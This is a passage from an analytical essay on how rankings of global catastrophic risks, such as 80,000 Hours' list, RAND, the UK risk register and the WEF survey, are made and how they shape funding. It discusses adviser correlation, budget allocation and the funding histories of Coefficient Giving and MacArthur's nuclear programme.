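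The argument about neglectedness depends on which spending is included. 80,000 Hours compared $1.265 trillion a year of climate finance with $410 million spent on factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000. On the old scale, that gap would equal about seven points. But climate finance includes ordinary commercial investment, for instance in power stations. 80,000 Hours elsewhere puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $6 billion to $10 billion a year. That is only 15 to 24 times the figure for factory farming, a gap of between two and three points.

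Either measure of spending can work if the analyst uses the same one to estimate solvability, because doubling all climate finance would achieve far more than doubling philanthropic spending. The 3,000-fold ratio is therefore weak evidence by itself. The case for the demotion is stronger if it relies on the low risk of extinction, at least for people who give great weight to future generations.

### The list since June 2025

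80,000 Hours reorganised its list again in June 2025. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* describes three main changes. The organisation added the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. It removed "meta" problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because they are ways of solving other problems and were hard to compare with them. It also grouped nuclear weapons under great power conflict and replaced separate categories with a more unified ranking.

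By June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed its core problems in this order:

1. Power-seeking AI systems
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

It listed "emerging priorities" separately, including the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human control to AI. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduces a nine-entry version from January, with emerging challenges fourth and wild animal suffering seventh.

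Some of these changes reveal little about the dangers themselves. Nuclear weapons lost their own entry because of a decision about categories, and AI now takes the first two places partly because 80,000 Hours split it into several problems.

The lower half of the list may also go out of date. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. If someone found a much cheaper way to cut emissions, climate change might stay in last place because nobody at the organisation had reassessed it.

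80,000 Hours is fairly sure that its ranking is wrong in some respects, and describes how other assumptions would change it. Someone who cares only about people alive today might still put AI and pandemics first if they expect transformative AI by about 2030. If they reject that forecast and also give no moral weight to animals, they might put global health first.

### Government and World Economic Forum lists

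The American law that defined existential risk in 2022 also required the government to assess global catastrophic risks. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2024, covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. RAND described the likelihood and consequences of each risk and how they might change over the next decade, but did not rank the risks in a single list. It judged that the risks from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes were steady, and that human activity could increase the other four.

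The UK National Risk Register places emergencies on a grid of likelihood and impact. For each danger, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", then estimate its likelihood over two years for deliberate attacks and five years for other events. The 2023 edition gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance and the highest impact score. The pandemic scenario involves up to 840,000 deaths in Britain, but the highest score starts at just over 1,000, so the scale cannot distinguish a national disaster from human extinction.

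For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders how severe various risks would be. Conflict between countries through trade and other economic measures ranked first over the next two years, and extreme weather ranked first over the next ten. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten.

| List | What it measures | Period | Result |
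|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Good done by one more person | No fixed limit | AI first |
| RAND | Likelihood and consequences | Mainly the next decade | No single order |
| UK register | Likelihood and impact in Britain | Two or five years | Pandemic among the most serious |
| World Economic Forum | Severity as respondents see it | Two or ten years | Economic conflict or extreme weather first |

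The time horizon explains part of the difference. A respondent who expects dangerous AI in eight years can reasonably rank it low over two years and high over ten. The UK government treats AI mainly as a long-term "chronic" risk and leaves it off the grid of emergencies.

Confidence in a remedy can only lower a danger's position in the UK register and the Forum's survey, but can also raise it on 80,000 Hours' list. A minister who needs to know what emergencies to prepare for has good reason to use the register, though a graduate choosing a career would learn little from it about where help is most useful.

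### How a community comes to agree

Agreement between lists is less convincing if the people behind them rely on one another. 80,000 Hours draws on research and advice from Coefficient Giving, which devised the framework, and from Forethought, where its co-founder MacAskill works. It also offers new newsletter subscribers a free copy of Ord's *The Precipice*. A participant in the discussion with Koehler pointed out that the website named six outside advisers, including Ord, Shah and Greaves, all with close ties to effective altruism. Koehler replied that there were many others, but that the organisation struggled to find credible experts outside its network who would give it their time.

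Statistics can show how much such connections matter. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent advisers:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the correlation is 0.5, 20 advisers are worth only 1.9 independent ones, and even 1,000 are worth slightly less than two. If the correlation is 0.1, 20 advisers are worth 6.9. An organisation whose advisers have a correlation of 0.5 would gain more from adding one well-informed outsider than from doubling the number of people it asks.

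Deference can create this correlation even when everyone is honest. Suppose Ana's evidence suggests a 10% risk and Ben's suggests 2%. Ana reports 10%, but Ben respects her judgement and reports 6%, halfway between the two. Carla has no evidence of her own, so she reports the average of their reported answers, 8%. A survey of all three then appears to show agreement among three people with evidence, when only two have any. The survey average is 8%, whereas Ana's and Ben's original estimates average 6%.

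Ben and Carla acted reasonably, since people who know less about a subject should usually give weight to those who know more. The mistake is counting their answers as independent. A survey can reduce the problem by asking each respondent for two figures, one based only on their own evidence and one that also accounts for other people's views.

How an organisation selects its members can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours seeks general advice from people who share its values, which makes sense because its readers need to know what follows from those values. But people who share values may also share forecasts about technology. Readers who disagree may leave, and most later feedback then comes from those who stayed. In the same discussion, a university teacher was reluctant to send students to 80,000 Hours if those students did not prioritise the far future.

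None of this proves the community wrong. Its leaders have been willing to change their minds, beginning with global poverty in 2009 and then moving to factory farming, existential risks and AI. But a small circle heavily influenced these moves. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord supplied the data on health programmes that led Todd to found the organisation, and researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord also worked, introduced it to the importance of future generations. The history is good evidence that people in that circle listen to each other's arguments, but weaker evidence that they listen to outsiders.

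### Cremer and Kemp's democratic proposal

Cremer and Kemp think that a small group should not decide which risks all of humanity takes. They note that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a few very rich donors fund much of the field's work. Its members also have political influence, for example through a think tank that advises the UK government. Cremer and Kemp propose surveys and citizens' assemblies on the futures people want, a more diverse group of researchers, and approval by ordinary citizens before governments adopt the field's recommendations.

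They give three reasons. Everyone has a stake in humanity's future, so everyone should have a say. Diverse groups make better decisions, according to mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. And voters can stop dangerous policies, because few would accept a great sacrifice of living people to slightly improve a distant civilisation's prospects.

The second reason is the most disputed. In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem does not support the claim that diversity beats ability. Their model also assumes that members of a group can recognise a better answer when someone finds one. That is plausible when engineers are looking for a design fault in an aeroplane, because they can test for it, but much less plausible when a group is estimating the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100.

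Cremer and Kemp have better evidence that the public can take large dangers seriously. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended extensive new policies, and people often become more concerned after studying the subject. But most participants already knew about climate change. An assembly on AI would have to rely on experts to explain the danger, so whoever chose the experts could influence the result.

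Democracy also leaves out many of the people at risk. Future generations cannot vote, and neither can foreigners who would suffer in a nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention partly avoids this problem because it relies on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which voters already accept in other areas.

The proposal is most convincing for questions of value. Citizens are as entitled as philosophers to decide whether technological stagnation is a catastrophe, or how much to spend on people not yet born, but they are less qualified than researchers to estimate how fast a virus would spread. An assembly could choose the goals and leave researchers to estimate what threatens those goals, though different assemblies might then produce different lists.

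A charity doesn't need a vote before it offers career advice that anyone can ignore. The case for requiring public approval is stronger when the same ideas guide laws or the powers of the police.

### Different people and connected risks

Seth Baum, a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, objects to ranking risks by tractability, because tractability depends on each person's background and opportunities. Nuclear weapons policy, for example, mainly offers good opportunities to people trained in both international security and catastrophic risk.

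Others have ranked the risks differently for different people. In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg put nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third for humanity as a whole. He said AI might still come first for a research group such as the Future of Humanity Institute, because the group could help address the subject's neglect. Age can matter too. The climate grantmaker Johannes Ackva told 80,000 Hours that much of the future course of emissions may be settled within 10 to 15 years, before many people now starting their careers are at their most productive.

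80,000 Hours' old scoring system allowed for such differences by adding as many as four points for personal fit. Four points represented a hundredfold difference, as large as the gap 80,000 Hours required between two problems before it trusted the comparison. On these figures, a reader's abilities could outweigh all but the largest differences on the list.

Baum also objects that the risks are connected. Nuclear power reduces emissions but can help countries acquire nuclear weapons. Better relations between governments, or a civilisation that recovers more easily from disasters, would help against many risks at once. A list with one row for each risk has no obvious place for work towards these goals.

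These connections can make an otherwise useful project harmful. Engineers have proposed using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, a thousandth of his figure for nuclear war. Explosives that removed the entire asteroid risk would still do more harm than good if they raised the risk from nuclear war by more than a thousandth of its present size.

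An analyst can allow for this by estimating how a project affects every risk, not only the one it is meant to reduce. Baum's objection is therefore decisive against choosing projects from a list of dangers alone, but less damaging to using a list to decide which projects to examine.

### Overlapping remedies

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a related objection in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009). Organisations often rank hazards and fund work on them in that order until the money runs out. Cox showed that this can waste money when the benefits of different measures depend on one another.

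For example, suppose a government has $2 billion and three programmes that cost $1 billion each. The table shows what each would achieve alone.

| Hazard | Programme | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Cleaner indoor air | 10 million |
| Natural pandemics | Stockpiles of masks | 9 million |
| Loss of sunlight after an eruption | Food reserves | 6 million |

The top two programmes on the list, cleaner air and masks, are the worst pair. Both pandemic programmes would protect many of the same people from the same infections, so together they would avert only 12 million expected deaths. Cleaner air and food reserves would avert 16 million, and masks and food reserves would avert 15 million.

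The government could avoid this mistake by ranking the programmes again after each purchase. Once it has paid for cleaner air, masks would avert only 2 million more deaths and food reserves 6 million. But this does not work when programmes are much more effective together than alone. Suppose early detection of new diseases and emergency vaccine factories would each avert 1 million expected deaths alone but 20 million together, and each also costs $1 billion. A government that buys one programme at a time will choose neither, even though they are the best pair.

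Cox was also concerned with measures that may fail together. If two programmes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that both fail is 50% when they depend on the same assumption, but only 25% when their assumptions are unrelated. Someone who counts only expected deaths would have no preference between these pairs, but a government that wants to avoid complete failure should choose the pair with unrelated assumptions. In each of these cases, the government needs to compare combinations of programmes, which is impossible with a ranking of single hazards.

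### Sharing a budget

Even a correct ranking does not show how much money each risk should receive. If returns to funding are logarithmic, the best split gives each risk a share proportional to its importance multiplied by its tractability, so the top risk should not get all the money.

Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and engineered pandemics 3%, and the world spends $1 billion on each. Spending 1% more would remove 0.05% of the AI risk or 0.1% of the pandemic risk. Importance multiplied by tractability is 0.5 for AI and 0.3 for pandemics. The reduction in each risk, in percentage points, is this product multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which spending grows. If the world has another $6 billion to spend, the best division of the $8 billion total is $5 billion for AI and $3 billion for pandemics.

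| Use of the extra $6 billion | Total for AI | Total for pandemics | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI | $7 billion | $1 billion | 0.97 points |
| Equal shares | $4 billion | $4 billion | 1.11 points |
| Proportional shares | $5 billion | $3 billion | 1.13 points |

Dividing the money equally, which requires no ranking, would achieve more than giving it all to the top risk and nearly as much as the best division. Moderate errors in the estimates therefore need not reduce the benefit much, as long as both risks get money.

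A single donor with $1 million, by contrast, can give all of it to the top risk, as long as too many others don't do the same. The first $667 million of new money should all go to AI, because until then the next dollar does more good there. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning. It aims its list at the largest gaps in what the world is doing now, and says the list would have to be completely different if everyone followed it. It recommends that groups of people who coordinate spread out over several problems.

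### Uses of a rough list

80,000 Hours answers critics of ranking that nobody can avoid setting priorities. Someone who refuses to compare problems still has to choose a job, and so chooses between problems without thinking about it. The organisation believes extra work on its top problems may do 100 to 1,000 times as much good as work on more familiar causes, such as education in rich countries.

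If the differences are anywhere near that large, an unreliable list can still help. Suppose working on one problem produces ten units of benefit, working on another produces one, and a list has a 70% chance of putting them in the right order. A reader who follows the list can expect 7.3 units, compared with 5.5 from choosing at random. If the better problem produces only 1.2 units, the figures are 1.14 and 1.10. The list helps most when the difference is large, and putting neighbouring entries in the wrong order usually does little harm.

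This defence requires the list to be better than chance, which is plausible for the broad groups but hard to verify for exact positions. It also supports using the list as a first step. A student can use the list to find several neglected problems, then try working on each to see where their work is most useful. A grantmaker can use it to choose fields to investigate, then compare proposals and how they would work together. An excellent project on nuclear war may be better than an ordinary one on AI, even if AI ranks higher.

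Several lists may be more useful than one. A participant in the discussion with Koehler suggested separate rankings for improving welfare in the next few decades, reducing global catastrophic risk over the same period, and reducing extinction risk this century. He guessed that farmed animals would top the first list, biological risks the second and AI the third. Readers could then choose the list that matched their goal, without an editor deciding for them how to weigh the suffering of farmed animals against a small chance of human extinction.

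## How rankings affect attention and funding

Philanthropists spend several times as much on climate change as on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids combined. Yet 80,000 Hours ranks climate change last, and Ord thinks AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. Among the other risks, philanthropists spend the most on AI, then pandemics, then nuclear war, which matches the order of Ord's estimates. Donors may have followed the rankings, but the orders could also match because donors and the people who compile rankings reacted to the same events.

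### Spending and staff

The table gives rough figures for each risk, the most recent where possible.

| Risk | Philanthropic spending | Government and commercial spending |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $6 billion to $10 billion a year | Over $1 trillion a year, including ordinary investment |
| AI | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 from Coefficient Giving alone | Safety teams at AI companies and government institutes |
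| Pandemics | Over $150 million from Coefficient Giving by September 2026 | Billions of dollars a year |
| Nuclear war | About $30 million a year | Tens of billions of dollars a year on US nuclear forces |
| Asteroids | Under $10 million a year in 2014 | A few hundred million dollars a year |

These figures count different things. The climate figures are the ones 80,000 Hours uses. The AI and pandemic figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and are commitments, some of which the funder will pay over several years. The AI figure covers technical safety research, security, and efforts to bring people into the field.

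The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder of AI safety. It also reports that another donor, Longview Philanthropy, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure.

The nuclear figure covers private giving. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) contrasts such giving with the $63.4 billion the US government spends each year. Most of that money pays for the weapons themselves, which might deter a war or make one worse, so it doesn't count as spending on risk reduction the way NASA's search for asteroids does.

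Estimates of how many people work on each risk are scarcer than funding estimates. In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, and more recent estimates reach a few thousand. Tens of millions of people work in clean energy, but most of them would have those jobs even if nobody worried about existential risk. People working on pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids are harder to count because many are doctors, diplomats or astronomers who spend only part of their time on catastrophes.

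### Spending for each point of risk

If every risk responded equally well to money, each should receive a share proportional to its size. The next table shows philanthropic spending on each risk divided by Ord's estimate of the existential risk it poses over the next hundred years, and by the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that it will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

| Risk | Philanthropic spending | Per point of risk, Ord | Per point of risk, superforecasters |
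|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1 billion | $100 million | $470 million |
| Engineered pandemics | $150 million | $45 million | $190 million |
| Nuclear war | $30 million | $300 million | $7.5 million |

Nuclear war receives three times as much funding as AI per percentage point of risk on Ord's figures, but about a sixtieth as much on the superforecasters' figures. A donor could therefore consider nuclear war well funded or badly neglected, depending on whether they count disasters from which humanity would recover. Counting government spending would change the comparison most for pandemics.

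By Ord's estimates, climate change receives $60 billion to $100 billion per percentage point of existential risk. Most climate donors want to prevent harms well short of extinction, such as floods and failed harvests, so a ranking of existential risks could hardly explain their giving.

### How Coefficient Giving chose its risks

Coefficient Giving is the clearest case of a ranking affecting funding, because it both ranked the risks and made the grants. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014), now its chief executive, listed the leading candidates in the order he would have picked them at the time: biosecurity, research on geoengineering and its governance, and AI.

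Berger expected work on all such risks to be hard, since people have little experience of them and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had helped. He thought their importance and the lack of other donors outweighed this. Nuclear weapons could do as much harm as the three risks he chose, but he considered the field more crowded. Nuclear security received tens of millions of dollars a year from philanthropists, and he knew of no other risk except climate change that received as much as $10 million.

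He was unsure that AI belonged on the list, because most AI researchers did not seem worried. His colleague Holden Karnofsky added a note that he found AI considerably more promising. Karnofsky thought the stakes justified work on AI even if the work had a fairly low chance of making a difference.

A conference in early 2015 strengthened the case for funding work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy (2015), as the funder was then called, described it as a major update to its views, because an open letter afterwards showed that many experts thought useful safety research could begin. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. The letter made AI risk look more tractable, but Musk's money made it less neglected, and the funder was unsure what gaps remained. It kept biosecurity first and put AI risk in the next group of priorities.

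Coefficient Giving's recent commitments reverse that order.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

The 2014 ranking was a good guide to which risks the organisation would fund, but not to how much each would get. It probably also affected which organisations exist today. Berger says in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, would not exist without philanthropic support. He has an incentive to say so, but the claim is plausible because few other donors were interested in AI safety at the time.

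A change in beliefs about tractability also preceded some of the growth. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), staff concluded in early 2025 that more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable, and that the field now mainly lacked money and people. They invited applications for a list of research topics, and grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The team had also started slowly in 2024 and simplified its approval process, so the new belief was probably not the only cause.

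On a rough calculation, about half of the 2026 increase in AI funding comes from a larger total budget and half from giving AI a larger share of it. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and expects to give $2 billion in 2026. At its 2025 share of about 35%, AI would receive roughly $700 million in 2026.

Coefficient Giving attributes the urgency mainly to the possibility that AI will transform the world within the next few years. Berger was once sceptical that work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. As recently as March 2026, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

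In 2014 he passed over nuclear war because nuclear security was a more crowded field than AI safety, but philanthropists now give at least 30 times as much to AI safety as to nuclear security. Neglectedness is now a reason to fund work on nuclear war, though a funder could still prefer AI safety because it thinks the danger from AI is greater or easier to reduce.

### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear work

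The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear arms control, after about four decades. It estimated that it provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for the field. Matthew Bunn, who directs a nuclear research project at Harvard, estimated 40% to 55% in an article by Bender (2021), *'A big blow'*. Toma's data suggest the share was closer to a third, or about $15 million of $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. The share depends on which grants count as nuclear work.

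The foundation's nuclear programme was one of its "Big Bets", large grant programmes with ambitious goals and a deadline. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. The foundation planned to help stabilise the system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025, and to have countries negotiate an agreement on these materials by 2030.

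MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to assess whether the plan was working. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) examined a programme that had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million. They found that grantees had achieved short-term results, such as keeping channels of communication between governments open and contributing to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But most of the progress on treaties and norms was "palliative", meaning it slowed a decline without reversing it.

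Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, write in *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* that it closed because the evaluators saw no clear "line of sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030. The foundation committed a final $30 million to help the field adjust.

Nuclear risk was rising at the time. The MacArthur Foundation itself concluded that the system of treaties and norms was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015. Toma lists five developments that increased the risk after 2015, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the growth of North Korea's arsenal, and Ord also judged that nuclear risk had risen. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which evaluates the final grants, acknowledges that the programme ended at a sensitive moment.

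MacArthur's case is therefore good evidence that doubt about tractability can end support for work on a growing risk. But the doubt concerned one strategy with a fixed deadline. The foundation warned readers not to treat the evaluation as a judgment of the whole field, and the evaluators identified opportunities for further work. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, asked why MacArthur didn't just change its strategy.

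Factors inside the foundation may partly explain why MacArthur ended its nuclear programme. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says that Big Bets are designed to be temporary. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the other Big Bets were closing too, including the one on climate change. The foundation also had a new president, John Palfrey, and the head of its nuclear programme had left. Still, MacArthur ended the programme earlier than planned, after the strategy review, so the review probably affected at least the timing.

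The goal may have made the work look less valuable than it was. Suppose the annual chance of nuclear war rose from 0.5% to 0.9% with the grants, but would have risen to 1% without them. The grants would have cut the risk by a tenth, but a funder who measured progress towards the goal would see a failure, because the world became more dangerous and came no closer to eliminating weapons material.

That comparison is hard to make. Bunn thinks the US Senate might not have ratified the New START treaty in 2010 without the organisations that MacArthur funded, but nobody can test this. The evaluators also found it hard to connect the grants to the number of nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed countries.

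A fall in funding should make the next dollar more valuable and so attract new donors. Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after MacArthur left, because Longview planned to give about $10 million. But *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* puts the fall at $20 million a year, from $50 million to $30 million. If returns are logarithmic, a fall of that size makes the next dollar two thirds more valuable, provided the field can still use it well.

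Other donors replaced only part of MacArthur's funding. Nearly half of the ten core organisations MacArthur supported at the end found some replacement money. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), a group of funders received nearly 500 applications for its first open round and chose 12 projects, with grants totalling $5.44 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest remaining donor in the field and has given just over $160 million in four decades. Coefficient Giving recently committed about the same amount, $160 million, to a single AI safety organisation, Resolution.

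### Crises, politics and donors' interests

Covid-19 gave governments an unusually strong reason to spend more on preventing pandemics. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed a programme of about $65 billion over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked Congress for $88 billion over five years. Congress did not approve that money. In August 2025, under President Trump, the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. Two of the most successful Covid-19 vaccines were based on mRNA technology.

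Britain had listed an influenza pandemic among its most serious risks for more than a decade before Covid-19, but the official inquiry found in 2024 that the country had been poorly prepared. A high place on a government list does not guarantee that a risk will get money or that officials will spend it on the right preparations.

Berger suggested in 2014 that no particular group has a strong incentive to demand that catastrophes be prevented, because the benefits are spread over everyone, including people not yet born. A recent disaster can create demand for a while, but voters and politicians soon have other concerns.

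Technology and wealth can also drive funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which led more people to worry about extinction. If so, concern and spending may have risen for the same reason, and the growth of AI safety funding after 2022 is only weak evidence that published rankings persuaded donors.

Many of the next donors may be people who became rich from AI. Smith describes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away nearly $40 billion annually. People who work at AI companies may give to AI safety because they understand the danger, because their colleagues care about it, or because they want to protect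 their industry's reputation. Their grants alone therefore don't show that they agree with a ranking.

Public lists may still influence such donors, or the people who apply for their money. Coefficient Giving directs newcomers to advice and job advertisements from 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI first, but it also helps fund 80,000 Hours. Someone who took that advice might have entered the field anyway after the release of ChatGPT. To measure a list's effect, researchers would need to compare similar donors or students who did and did not see it, or who saw its items in different orders.

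### How funding changes a risk's rank

Money spent on a risk makes it less neglected. If total spending on AI safety grew sixfold, as Coefficient Giving's has since 2024, the next dollar would do a sixth as much good, assuming logarithmic returns. AI could then keep its place in the ranking only if people came to think it was more dangerous or more tractable, or if it had started far enough ahead.

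If Ord's estimates are right and the two risks are equally tractable, an extra dollar would do less good on AI than on engineered pandemics once AI received more than about three times as much money from all sources. Coefficient Giving committed 5.4 times as much to AI in 2025. That split could still be sensible, because governments spend billions on pandemics. But the new fortunes from AI could fund AI safety well past the point where the next dollar does more good elsewhere. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) models how much of this money might reach the field and asks how much it could use well.

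Early money can also make later money more effective. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety and security. A funder with $10 million for research can therefore choose from many more good researchers than in 2019.

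Coefficient Giving is spending quickly partly because it expects more donors to arrive and thinks organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. If the money arrived before organisations had the staff to spend it well, the value of each additional dollar might fall even faster than logarithmic returns would imply.

The people a field trains also keep its problem prominent by publishing findings, advising governments and applying for grants. Many of them believe the problem deserves more attention and funding. Coefficient Giving treats its rising totals as a sign that it is finding many good opportunities, but it also encourages its grantees to propose larger budgets. The number of attractive proposals is therefore partly a result of earlier funding, and it is poor evidence that AI should still rank first unless the funder compares those proposals with other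 uses of the money.

Coefficient Giving tries to shift money between causes until an extra dollar does about equal good in each. But Berger now wants to emphasise ambitious goals more and these trade-offs less. He argues that some of the best grants looked unpromising until staff found a founder and helped start an organisation. That is a good reason to build new fields, but the approach favours causes that already have staff looking for founders.

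The same process can work in reverse. When nuclear funding falls, experienced people leave for other jobs and fewer students enter the field. Toma warned that this loss of expertise might be irreversible. Nuclear war then becomes more neglected, but it may also become less tractable because fewer people know how to work on it. A donor who returned after ten years might find fewer promising projects and conclude that MacArthur had been right to leave.

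### Competition for attention

Some psychologists believe that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one danger leaves less for another. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) tested this by surveying the same 1,858 British residents before and during the Covid-19 pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19. Because the same people answered both times, the result cannot come from a change in participants. But everyone lived through the pandemic, so the researchers could not observe how concern would have changed without it.

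Other studies conflict with this result. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that people worried less about climate change, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it during the pandemic, and that they also worry less about it during armed conflicts. The review calls the evidence mixed. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, covering a pandemic leaves newspapers less room for climate change, but readers can worry about both.

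One crisis may increase concern about another. *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* studied Chinese chief executives. On average, they agreed more strongly that climate change was as serious a global crisis as Covid-19 (3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5) than that damage to nature had caused the outbreak (3.24). The researchers concluded that fear of another global crisis was the main reason the pandemic changed the executives' beliefs about the climate. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because people can agree with a statement that didn't change their minds.

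Critics of existential risk research similarly claim that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophes.

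The experiments are strong evidence that headlines about existential risk don't distract individual readers from present harms, at least just after they see a few. But participants could say they were very worried about everything, while governments and donors have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open how talk of existential risk affects funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

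*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions whether talk of extinction reduces institutions' efforts against present harms. For this criticism to hold, such talk would have to cause something, such as more investment in AI, that in turn reduces those efforts. The paper finds reasons to doubt each step. For example, AI companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

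Concern seems to matter for public spending. *Credible Threat* reports that people who see a greater threat from a pandemic or climate change are more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it, even after accounting for factors such as politics. This is only a correlation, and support in a survey doesn't guarantee that Congress will vote for the money, as the years after Covid-19 showed.

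Whether spending on one risk displaces spending on another depends on whether the total budget is fixed. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $34 million in 2025, with around 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Once that total was fixed, each extra dollar for AI left one less for other causes. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, is increasing its grants for AI, biosecurity, global health and farm animals together. There is also no sign that MacArthur's nuclear money went to AI, since Bender reports that the foundation expected to spend it on its other programmes, such as climate change and education.
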